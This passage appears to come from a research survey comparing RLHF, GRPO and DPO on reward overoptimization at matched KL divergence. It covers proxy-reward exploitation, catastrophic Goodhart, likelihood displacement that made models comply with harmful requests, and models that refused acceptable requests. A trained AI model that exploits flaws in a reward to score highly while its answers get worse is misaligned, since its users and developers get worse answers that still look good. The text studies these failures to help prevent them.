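Yao and colleagues did not match the algorithms on KL divergence. All three used the same penalty coefficient, 0.04, and the same number of passes through the data, but RLOO applied the penalty through the reward, and the paper does not report the KL divergence each model reached. The runs also reached different levels of proxy reward. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO gained reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so GRPO may have exploited the reward less because it had optimized less by the time training stopped.

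Yao and colleagues suggest instead that GRPO's scaling dilutes extreme rewards and that DAPO's limits protect larger models better, but they did not test these explanations separately. The ranking changes with model size, which is another reason not to treat any of the three as generally safer. The experiment also measured needless refusal, which makes a model less useful but is a different failure from complying with harmful requests.

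### Which parts of the amount view survive

KL divergence remains a good guide to answer quality for developers who keep the method and the reward model fixed. They can expect quality to peak and then decline, and can use a few early measurements to estimate the KL divergence at which it peaks. The estimate may also apply to a policy of another size. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the larger policy improved less with optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same as the smaller policy's.

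Methods differed in answer quality at equal KL divergence, contrary to the amount view's prediction. The gaps between best-of-n and PPO, and between online and offline IPO, were large enough that a KL limit chosen for one method could be too strict or too loose for another. A defender of the amount view could propose proxy reward as a better measure of the amount of optimization, which works fairly well for best-of-n and PPO but leaves PPO's higher peak unexplained. Proxy reward is of little use for direct methods.

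Answer quality fell with best-of-n, PPO, IPO with fresh answers and three direct methods with fixed data when they were pushed far enough against an imperfect source of preferences. Changing the algorithm moved or raised the peak, but in most of these experiments quality still fell afterward. The closest safety parallel would be a harmful behavior that the score mistakenly rewards. Developers should then expect any of these methods to increase that behavior eventually, though not at the same KL divergence.

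Replacing the reward model during training may improve answer quality more than changing the algorithm. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the effect of training a new proxy on fresh comparisons at k evenly spaced points. For the same total distance d, the final gold reward would be β × d × ln k higher than with a single proxy. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that every new proxy is as good as the first and that distances add up across stages. If it holds, the damage depends less on the total distance a model moves than on how far it moves while training against any one proxy.

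## What a fair comparison between methods must hold fixed

A difference in answer quality between methods at equal KL divergence does not by itself show that the algorithm matters. Two models can be equally far from their reference model even though one was optimized much more strongly for the score, which is why Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare algorithms. Published comparisons also tend to change other things along with the method, such as the starting model, the learning rate or the source of the training answers.

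### One enormous error in the score

LawrenceC's example from the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post also shows what equal KL divergence can hide. In it, one bad answer scores 100,000, and a million ordinary answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. Suppose all these answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ordinary scores are correct, and the bad answer is really worth 0. Best-of-100 then has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats from the reference model and returns the bad answer on about one in 10,000 prompts.

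Ideal RL instead finds the policy with the highest average proxy reward for its KL budget. Each percentage point of probability on the bad answer adds about 1,000 to that average, while improving the ordinary answers could add at most 50. The best policy therefore gives the bad answer as often as the budget allows and hardly changes the mix of ordinary answers. If it gives the bad answer with probability q, its KL divergence is almost exactly

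q × ln(q / 0.000001) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)

which reaches 3.6 nats at q = 0.31.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Bad answer | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1 in a million | 50 | 50 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 109 | 99 |
| Ideal RL, same KL as best-of-100 | 3.6 | 31% | 30,700 | 35 |
| Ideal RL, same proxy reward as best-of-100 | 0.003 | 0.06% | 109 | 50 |

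When ideal RL is matched to best-of-100 on KL divergence, it gives worse answers than the reference model. When it is matched on proxy reward, it stays very close to the reference model and its answers are about as good, but it still gives the bad answer six times as often as best-of-100. Neither match makes the two methods equivalent, because nearly all of RL's gain in proxy reward comes from the proxy's error, while most of best-of-100's gain comes from better answers.

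Best-of-n avoids most of the damage because it uses only the ranking of the answers. If all rewards were capped at 100, ideal RL at 3.6 nats would also give the bad answer about once in 10,000 prompts, and its average true reward would rise to 99.

### When a KL limit gives no protection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the problem with a single absurd score, for heavy-tailed rewards. Extremely high values of these rewards are rare but not exponentially rare, meaning that the probability of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

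Suppose that the proxy rewards of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite average, and that the reward depends only on the finished answer. Then for any target reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. To construct one, pick a very high score t and raise the total probability of all answers above it to c/t. These answers alone then contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

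(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(score above t)]

and it shrinks to zero as t grows. For instance, let the share of answers scoring above t be 1/t³, and let c be 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives these answers 1% of the time and moves 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, it gives them 0.01% of the time and moves only 0.0024 nats, yet they still add at least 10 to the average. If the share fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the same construction would cost about 10 nats at any large t.

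If true reward is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference model cannot have a much higher average true reward, however high its proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward itself is light-tailed and unbounded.

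Filtering has the same weakness. If the errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true reward does, then answers that pass a strict enough threshold are on average no better than the reference model's. So replacing RL with filtering would not solve the problem, although it greatly reduces the damage in LawrenceC's example.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist at small KL divergence, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. On 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model, the scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average answer, so producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward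 by only 0.02. Because the sequence was so improbable, producing it that often would require a KL divergence of 13.4 nats.

Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible answers. But if current reward models do have light tails, something else must explain why answer quality falls in overoptimization experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors are not independent of true reward, so that answers it overrates tend to be worse.

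### Limiting χ² divergence instead

KL divergence treats rare answers leniently because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. If a policy gives an answer a million times as often as the reference model does, the logarithm is only 13.8. Two groups have proposed limiting the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

χ² = Σ policy(answer) × [policy(answer) / reference(answer)] − 1

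In LawrenceC's example, best-of-100 has a χ² divergence of 49, while ideal RL at the same KL divergence has one of about 94,000. That RL policy gives the bad answer 31% of the time, and its average true reward is 35. The policy with the highest average proxy reward at a χ² divergence of 49 does far better, giving the bad answer 0.7% of the time with an average true reward of 82, but it is still worse than best-of-100.

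χ² divergence suits this problem because it limits the reward model's average error on the policy's answers. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's answers is at most e × √(1 + χ²), which is about 7e for best-of-100. KL divergence gives no such limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, its average on the policy's answers can be arbitrarily large even when e is finite and the KL divergence is small.

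*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into DPO by replacing each log-ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm and capping the result. The added term limits how much more common any answer can become. If the range of rewards is 10 times β, some answers can become about 22,000 times as common under an ordinary KL penalty, compared with a factor on the order of 11 under the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data covers well. The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy, and the guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of true rewards grows.

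Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between proxy and true reward on the reference model's behavior. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

With r = 0.8, a policy that gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward at a χ² divergence of 4 must gain at least 1 standard deviation of true reward. At a χ² divergence of 12, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any gain in true reward.

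In their language model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no penalty. The 0.13 difference between the medians for the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), though the χ² runs varied less (0.07). The experiment measured answer quality, and gives little reason to think χ² divergence would predict safety failures much better than KL divergence does.

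### Choices in measuring KL divergence

Researchers who keep KL divergence must still choose its direction, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and one method trains it to refuse 50% of the time while another trains it to refuse 99.99% of the time. The first policy has moved about five times as far from the original model by reverse KL (0.51 nats against 0.10), but the second has moved further by forward KL (0.60 nats against 0.37).

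Averaging over many prompts dilutes a large change on a few of them, so a safety comparison needs separate figures for harmful and ordinary prompts. If one method produces longer answers than another, matching them on KL divergence per token will select different checkpoints than matching them on KL divergence per answer.

Some estimators of KL divergence are also much noisier than others. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion language models, lists three, which use the ratio d = reference(answer) / policy(answer):

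- k1 = −ln d
- k2 = (ln d)² / 2
- k3 = d − 1 − ln d

For the policy that refuses half the time, k1 and k3 both average the correct 0.51 nats, while k2 averages 0.73. The k1 estimate is negative for every refusal, and its standard deviation is 1.10, compared with 0.30 for k3. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 nats therefore requires about 480 samples with k1 but 36 with k3. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by calculating the divergence exactly over all possible next tokens at each position. When they used this estimator in RLHF, training was steadier and more of the resulting models had the highest reward for their KL divergence.

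An accurate estimator of KL divergence can still make a faulty penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that putting the k3 estimator directly into the loss, as GRPO implementations do, produces a gradient that differs on average from the true gradient of reverse KL. Two runs with the same penalty coefficient β may therefore have different effective penalties, so researchers should match models on their measured distance from the reference model rather than on β.

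Some KL divergence also has nothing to do with the reward. If a model used two greetings equally often and training leaves it with only one, it has diverged by 0.69 nats, slightly more than under best-of-4 sampling, even if the greeting has no effect on the score. A method that causes more of this drift will appear to do less harm at equal KL divergence.

The kind of output a model moves toward matters as well as how far it moves. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of a proxy reward model with those of a gold reward model. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only tokens that the proxy's training data made plausible in context, and on 58.1% of pairs otherwise. The paper's method penalizes the implausible tokens, and its gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where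 runs with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to overoptimize.

### Confounds in the comparisons of DPO and PPO

Two studies from 2024 show how much of an apparent difference between algorithms can come from other choices. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the safer answer unless both were safe, and then the more helpful one. Other models scored the results, measuring helpfulness against a model released by the dataset's creators.

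| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from a model trained on everyday requests | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs in which both answers are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on fresh answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
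| PPO from the model trained on everyday requests | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The DPO model in the table's first row was far less safe than the PPO model. Changing the starting model and removing some pairs closed most of the gap without changing the algorithm, and repeated DPO closed the rest, though it remained less helpful. Repeated DPO changed several things at once: the model wrote new answers, a reward model labeled them, and each round reset the reference model, so the penalty no longer limited the total distance from the starting model. Xu and colleagues did not match the models on KL divergence, so the table cannot show whether PPO was safer because of its algorithm or because of how far it moved from its starting model.

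Tuning effort can also determine which method looks better. On introductory programming problems, Xu and colleagues' 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after SFT. PPO with a basic setup cut this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantage, which compares each answer's reward with a baseline, brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A team that tried only the basic setup would have concluded that PPO damages the model. Updating the reference model also makes KL figures hard to compare, because the penalty then measures distance from a model that changes during training.

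Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled the data better in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter starting model, Tülu 2, with each algorithm on the same five preference datasets. PPO's safety score was on average 2.3 points higher, but the whole advantage came from one dataset.

| Preference data | DPO safety score | PPO safety score |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
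| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

The starting model scored 91.8. On the four datasets other than Chatbot Arena, DPO scored 0.2 points higher on average. Ivison and colleagues suspect that volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, preferred more toxic answers. Across a wider set of 14 datasets, DPO's safety scores ranged from 58.1 to 93.1. The choice of data therefore mattered much more than the algorithm, which supports the view that failures depend on what training changes.

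The algorithm may still have mattered on the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO lost about half as many points as DPO. But PPO's reward model may have learned less of the voters' preference for toxic answers than DPO learned from the raw votes, or PPO may have changed the model less. Ivison and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

The stopping point can also change which method ranks higher. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, scores on a chat-quality test kept improving, while scores on mathematics and on following precise instructions fell. Researchers who compare only final checkpoints may therefore be comparing one method near its peak with another past its peak.

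Where the training answers come from can change the ideal policy, even with the same loss, the same human preferences and perfect fitting. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this for IPO, which raises an answer's probability according to how often people prefer it to the answers in the dataset. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 90% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. If 80% of the sampled answers are B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, A wins 62% of its comparisons and B wins 54%. If 80% are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A wins 83% and B wins 88%. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives A more than twice as often as B in the first case, and B 1.7 times as often as A in the second.

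### A test in which learning rate mattered more

Comparisons of RL with SFT usually change the source of the answers, the training signal and the learning rate together. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (September 2026) varied these choices separately in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. Either the student or the teacher wrote the answers, and the loss was either forward or reverse KL divergence between the two models. KL was therefore the training objective here, not a measure of movement from the reference model. They trained the students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, then measured forgetting on seven other benchmarks.

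At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average score on those benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers made much less difference. In a finer comparison on arithmetic, students trained on the teacher's answers usually forgot slightly less, contrary to the idea that on-policy training causes less forgetting. With forward KL, accuracy on the new tasks stayed between 71% and 73% at both learning rates, so the higher rate increased forgetting without any benefit.

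These results fit the amount view fairly well. At the lower rate, more than 85% of the weights barely changed, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher rate, so the students that forgot more had probably also moved further from their starting weights. Piskorz and colleagues measured accuracy and forgetting, not safety. They also used distillation, which gives feedback on every token, while RL usually gives one score per answer, so their experiment does not rule out an advantage for on-policy RL. But it shows that researchers who compare methods without matching learning rates could mistake the effect of the learning rate for the effect of on-policy training.

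### A design that could separate the three positions

A decisive experiment would run best-of-n, expert iteration, DPO and policy-gradient RL from the same starting model with the same proxy reward. The reward should have a known flaw that bears on safety, such as a small bonus for complying with harmful requests, and its extreme scores should be capped. The proxy reward would also label DPO's preference pairs, so that DPO would not learn from human votes that the other methods never saw.

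To separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the answers' source, researchers could save the answers from the RL run and use them for SFT and DPO. They could also run DPO on answers generated by the current version of the model it is training. Each method would get the same number of tuning trials and be run with several learning rates and random seeds, since changing only the seed affected safety in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues.

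Researchers would save checkpoints throughout training, at KL divergences of, say, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats. Best-of-n could also reach 8 nats, using about 8,000 samples per prompt. At every checkpoint, researchers would measure proxy reward, answer length, KL divergence in both directions on harmful and ordinary prompts, and the rate of harmful answers according to judges who are not part of the proxy. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes roughly 1,100 independent answers per model, so small safety benchmarks would miss many real differences.

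Researchers would compare the methods at equal KL divergence and again at equal proxy reward. LawrenceC's example shows that two methods may never match on both at once. Varying the KL penalty and the learning rate would help, because each method would then produce checkpoints with many combinations of KL divergence and proxy reward. Where the methods' combinations overlap, researchers could compare checkpoints that match on both.

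To test the third position, researchers would also repeat the whole experiment with a second reward that gives the same bonus for a harmless feature, such as a cheerful tone, instead of for compliance.

If the amount of optimization matters, methods matched on distance and reward should give harmful answers equally often under each reward. If the algorithm matters, some methods should remain safer than others after matching, even when the learning rate and the source of the answers are also the same. If the most important factor is what training changes, switching from the compliance bonus to the tone bonus should reduce harmful answers far more than switching methods does, even though the models have moved just as far.

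## Failures particular to direct preference methods

Direct preference methods can use the same human preference data as RL, but standard versions never sample from the model during training. If the algorithm matters for safety, this difference could be one reason. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to use DPO to make two models refuse harmful requests more often, but both models refused less often after training.

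### Answers that the loss ignores

The DPO loss for one preference pair is ln(1 + e^(−β × m)), where m is again the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on this difference. If training lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the rejected one by a larger factor, m rises and the loss falls. The probability that the pair loses then goes to other answers, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

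Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with refusal A 50% of the time, refusal B 40% and compliance 10%. The dataset contains one pair, in which A is preferred to B. The table shows three policies that would lower the loss at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Refusal A | Refusal B | Compliance | DPO loss | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.693 | 0 |
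| Intended result | 82% | 8% | 10% | 0.595 | 0.27 |
| Drifted | 44% | 4% | 52% | 0.595 | 0.69 |
| Always refusal A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

The intended and drifted policies have the same loss because both give A ten times as often as B, yet the intended policy complies 10% of the time and the drifted one 52%. Raising β would not make their losses differ, since β only multiplies m, which is the same for both.

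This is consistent with the proof that DPO and RL share an ideal policy, because the proof assumes preferences that cover every possible answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens without full coverage. If a policy minimizes the loss, so does any policy made by shrinking its probabilities for all the answers in the data by a common factor and dividing the remaining probability among unseen answers in any way.

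Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RL could reach with a reward model fitted to the same data also minimizes the DPO loss, but not the reverse. DPO can therefore exploit any error that RL can, and it can also drift in ways that RL's KL penalty rules out. In their example, the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. DPO can raise the third answer to 90%, but RL cannot because the KL penalty would be infinite. In a real language model, the penalty would be large rather than infinite. In a test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised one unseen answer from 11% to 23%. PPO kept unseen answers rare, although its reward model also overrated some of them.

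*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains the problem with linear algebra. The log-ratio of each possible answer is an unknown, and each preference pair constrains only the difference between two unknowns. There are far more possible answers than pairs, so many policies fit the data equally well. For example, if one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model gives both equally often, any policy that keeps A and B equally likely minimizes the loss, including one that almost always gives a third answer.

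The same paper tested this on a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. The training data was a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely.

The under-constraint argument explains why the loss doesn't prevent drift, but not what causes it. Kim and colleagues show that if answers did not affect one another, a small update on one pair would make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. In a real network, an update to one answer also changes others related in meaning, and they attribute displacement partly to this effect.

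### Training to refuse that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

The first experiments used one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and each run trained on only one prompt. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over runs. "Yes" gained 40 percentage points within five updates, but by 25 updates most of the probability had moved to other forms of "no". In Gemma-2B, a form of "yes" had one of the three largest early gains in probability in at most three of ten runs.

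Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's hidden representation, the list of numbers that encodes the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden representation. A DPO update moves the hidden representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If these two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise the logit of a token with a different meaning.

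In a made-up example, the first number in each vector stands for negation and the second for emphasis:

- No = (2, 0)
- Never = (2, 2)
- Yes = (−2, −1)

The token vector for "No" minus the one for "Never" is (0, −2). Moving the hidden representation by half that difference leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If "No" started at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, their probabilities become 75%, 0.6% and 24%. "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but "Yes" is also more than twice as likely as before. Real training also updates the token vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that if DPO trained only those vectors on a single pair of one-word responses, the preferred word could not become less likely.

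For longer answers, they add up the hidden representations at every token position. With P as the sum for the preferred answer and R as the sum for the rejected one, their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = P · R − P · P

where the dot means an inner product. A higher score predicts more displacement. They tested this by training models on groups of 512 preference pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred answers lost probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

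In the main experiment, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model marked refusals as better than other answers, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. In one example, Llama had refused twice to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

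Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies: adding an SFT term to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and using human-labeled pairs that each contained one refusal and one harmful answer.

| Training | Change in preferred answers' log-probability, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
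| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

Refusals became more common in the filtered runs, even though the preferred answers still lost a great deal of probability. The harm therefore came from probability moving to compliance instead of to other refusals, not from the fall in likelihood alone.

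The filter's success is weaker evidence than it looks. It kept 5% of the data, which is only about 18 pairs and less than one training batch, so the filtered runs had far fewer updates. The benefit disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the pairs. The human-labeled pairs are better evidence that the content of the pairs matters, because that dataset was full-sized, though its runs used a lower learning rate. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also reduced refusals.

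### When a falling likelihood is harmless

DPO often makes preferred answers less likely, even when it improves the model. Developers commonly run SFT on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble a sample from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that their average fall in log-probability is then roughly the forward KL divergence between the reference model and the policy. This divergence cannot be negative, so almost any movement away from the reference model makes the preferred answers less likely on average.

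In the paper's summarization experiments, win rates rose as the preferred answers became less likely, then declined past a threshold. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) add in *The Importance of Online Data* that a fall in the preferred answers' probability is desirable when the dataset contains only mediocre answers and the network can generalize from them to better ones. Without that generalization, DPO may make worse answers more likely instead. A developer who watches only the probability of the preferred answers can't tell whether better or worse answers are replacing them.

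### Correcting the drift

An SFT term rewards the model for raising the preferred answer's probability, so training can no longer lower the loss just by making the rejected answer's probability fall faster than the preferred answer's. The term adds a coefficient that developers must tune, and it pulls the model toward the given answers even when the model could write better ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related method, DPO-Positive, that prevents the preferred answer's probability from falling. Because some of that fall can occur as the model improves, preventing it entirely may also limit what the model learns.

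The source of the preferred answers also matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of refusals for safety DPO on a small language model. Training on human-written refusals, which the model had been unlikely to produce, made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on refusals the model wrote under a special system prompt taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects.

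Sampling from the current model addresses the drift more directly, because it lets developers estimate and penalize reverse KL divergence. Song and colleagues prove that when the data covers too few answers, a policy trained by DPO can have infinite reverse KL divergence from the reference model, whereas RL's KL penalty can limit this divergence. Their hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new samples. On Reddit summaries, it had a higher win rate and less KL divergence than DPO. HyPO needs no reward model and no labels for the new samples, but developers must spend compute generating text throughout training.

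Another option is to repeat DPO on newly generated pairs. In the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, two rounds were enough to make 99.7% of answers safe. After four rounds, nearly every answer was safe but less helpful. Repeated DPO also damaged programming ability. On a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT, 3.2% after repeated DPO and 22.4% after PPO. Ordinary DPO on fixed pairs reduced the score to zero, and the model often wrote meaningless code.

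Sampling answers from the model only once is not enough to prevent this failure. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the models generated the answers before training, so DPO could not correct the models when they began to comply with harmful requests. Repeated sampling fixes this only if it produces useful pairs. As a model becomes safer, more of its pairs will contain two refusals, the kind of pair that led models to comply in that experiment.

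Researchers are still looking for better remedies for displacement. *Suan* (2026) attributes it to the structure of the gradients in direct preference methods, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) explores alternatives to DPO's KL divergence.

### Broken formats and misleading margins

Two small experiments from 2026 found other problems with DPO. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two coordinates for a loudspeaker's settings. The table shows how often the models wrote the coordinates in the required format.

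| β | DPO, 0.5 billion parameters | DPO, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO, both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94–100% |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to its lack of fresh samples. GRPO penalized every malformed answer the model produced during training, while DPO could penalize only those in its dataset. A low β cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger model also failed at β = 1. At β = 0 the DPO loss is constant and the model has nothing to learn from it, so the 0% success rate there may just be that of the untrained model. The experiment covered two small models on one narrow task and did not measure safety.

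Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report a different failure in a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained an earlier version of the model with DPO at β = 0.1 to prefer refusals over its own harmful answers. By the end of training, it ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly, and the average margin, β × m, reached 1.03. Yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four from its training data.

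The preferred refusals had become more likely, so this was not likelihood displacement. Their average log-ratio rose by 8.5 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 5,000 in probability. But a refusal that starts at one in a billion would still be only about one in 200,000 after such an increase. The margin measures change relative to the reference model, so it can be large even when the model almost never gives the preferred answer.

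The next version of the model, trained with SFT on refusals, refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests. However, an early training mix with little general data made the model refuse half of 34 acceptable requests, and the final version still refused 9.2% of 184. Menezes and colleagues did not compare DPO and SFT under matched conditions, and they tested the DPO model on only 20 requests. Their DPO result is weak evidence that DPO can't teach refusal, but it is a good reason to check what a DPO model writes.

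### Whether equal KL divergence would remove the failures

A KL limit would prevent some of this damage. DPO can move a model very far from the reference model without any term in its loss measuring the distance. Developers who measured KL divergence on fresh samples could therefore stop training before the worst drift. But a limit loose enough to allow a good policy can also allow a bad one. In the three-answer example, the policy that always refuses and the one that complies 52% of the time are both 0.69 nats from the reference model.

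The same is true at the refusal rates in the Llama experiment. Suppose the model initially refused each prompt with probability 74.4%. A policy that always refused would be 0.30 nats from the initial model, and another policy at the same distance could refuse only 38% of the time. That is close to the 33.4% that Razin and colleagues observed after DPO.

Razin and colleagues did not report KL divergence or train an RL model on the same preferences, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain in a matched comparison. The mathematics still gives some support to the view that failures follow the training algorithm. Training on fixed pairs leaves unseen answers unconstrained, whereas RL samples such answers once they become common and can make them less likely again. RL has this advantage only if the reward model gives harmful answers low scores.

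DPO made the same two models less safe when most pairs contained two refusals, but not when each pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. The method makes the drift possible, and the data strongly affects whether it leads to compliance with harmful requests. Developers who use DPO for safety can reduce the risk by choosing pairs that differ in safety and checking the model's refusals during training.

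## Forgetting and lost refusals after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

When developers train a model on a new task, it often gets worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Experiments on forgetting provide the strongest direct evidence for the amount view, because several teams measured both how far each model had moved from its starting point and how much it had forgotten. But forgetting benchmarks mostly test capabilities, such as general knowledge and programming, so a model can pass all of them and still have stopped refusing harmful requests.

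### Forgetting plotted against KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO under different settings. The SFT answers for mathematics and science came from stronger models. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The researchers then used six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming to measure how much each model had forgotten.

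At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost many of them. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks. The comparison covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for both methods, so the learning-rate effect that Piskorz and colleagues found probably does not explain the whole gap.

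To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than was practical with language models, so they used a toy version of the problem. They trained a small network to label pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. During fine-tuning, a label counted as correct if it had the same parity as the digit. SFT taught one arbitrary choice of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while RL rewarded any correct label. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

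The choice of labels has a large effect on how far the network moves. Suppose that, for an even digit, the network starts by assigning a probability of 18% to each of the five even labels and 2% to each odd label. One trained network assigns 19.8% to each even label and 0.2% to each odd label. Another assigns 98.2% to the label 0 and 0.2% to every other label. Both are correct 99% of the time, but the first has moved 0.14 nats by forward KL and the second 3.16.

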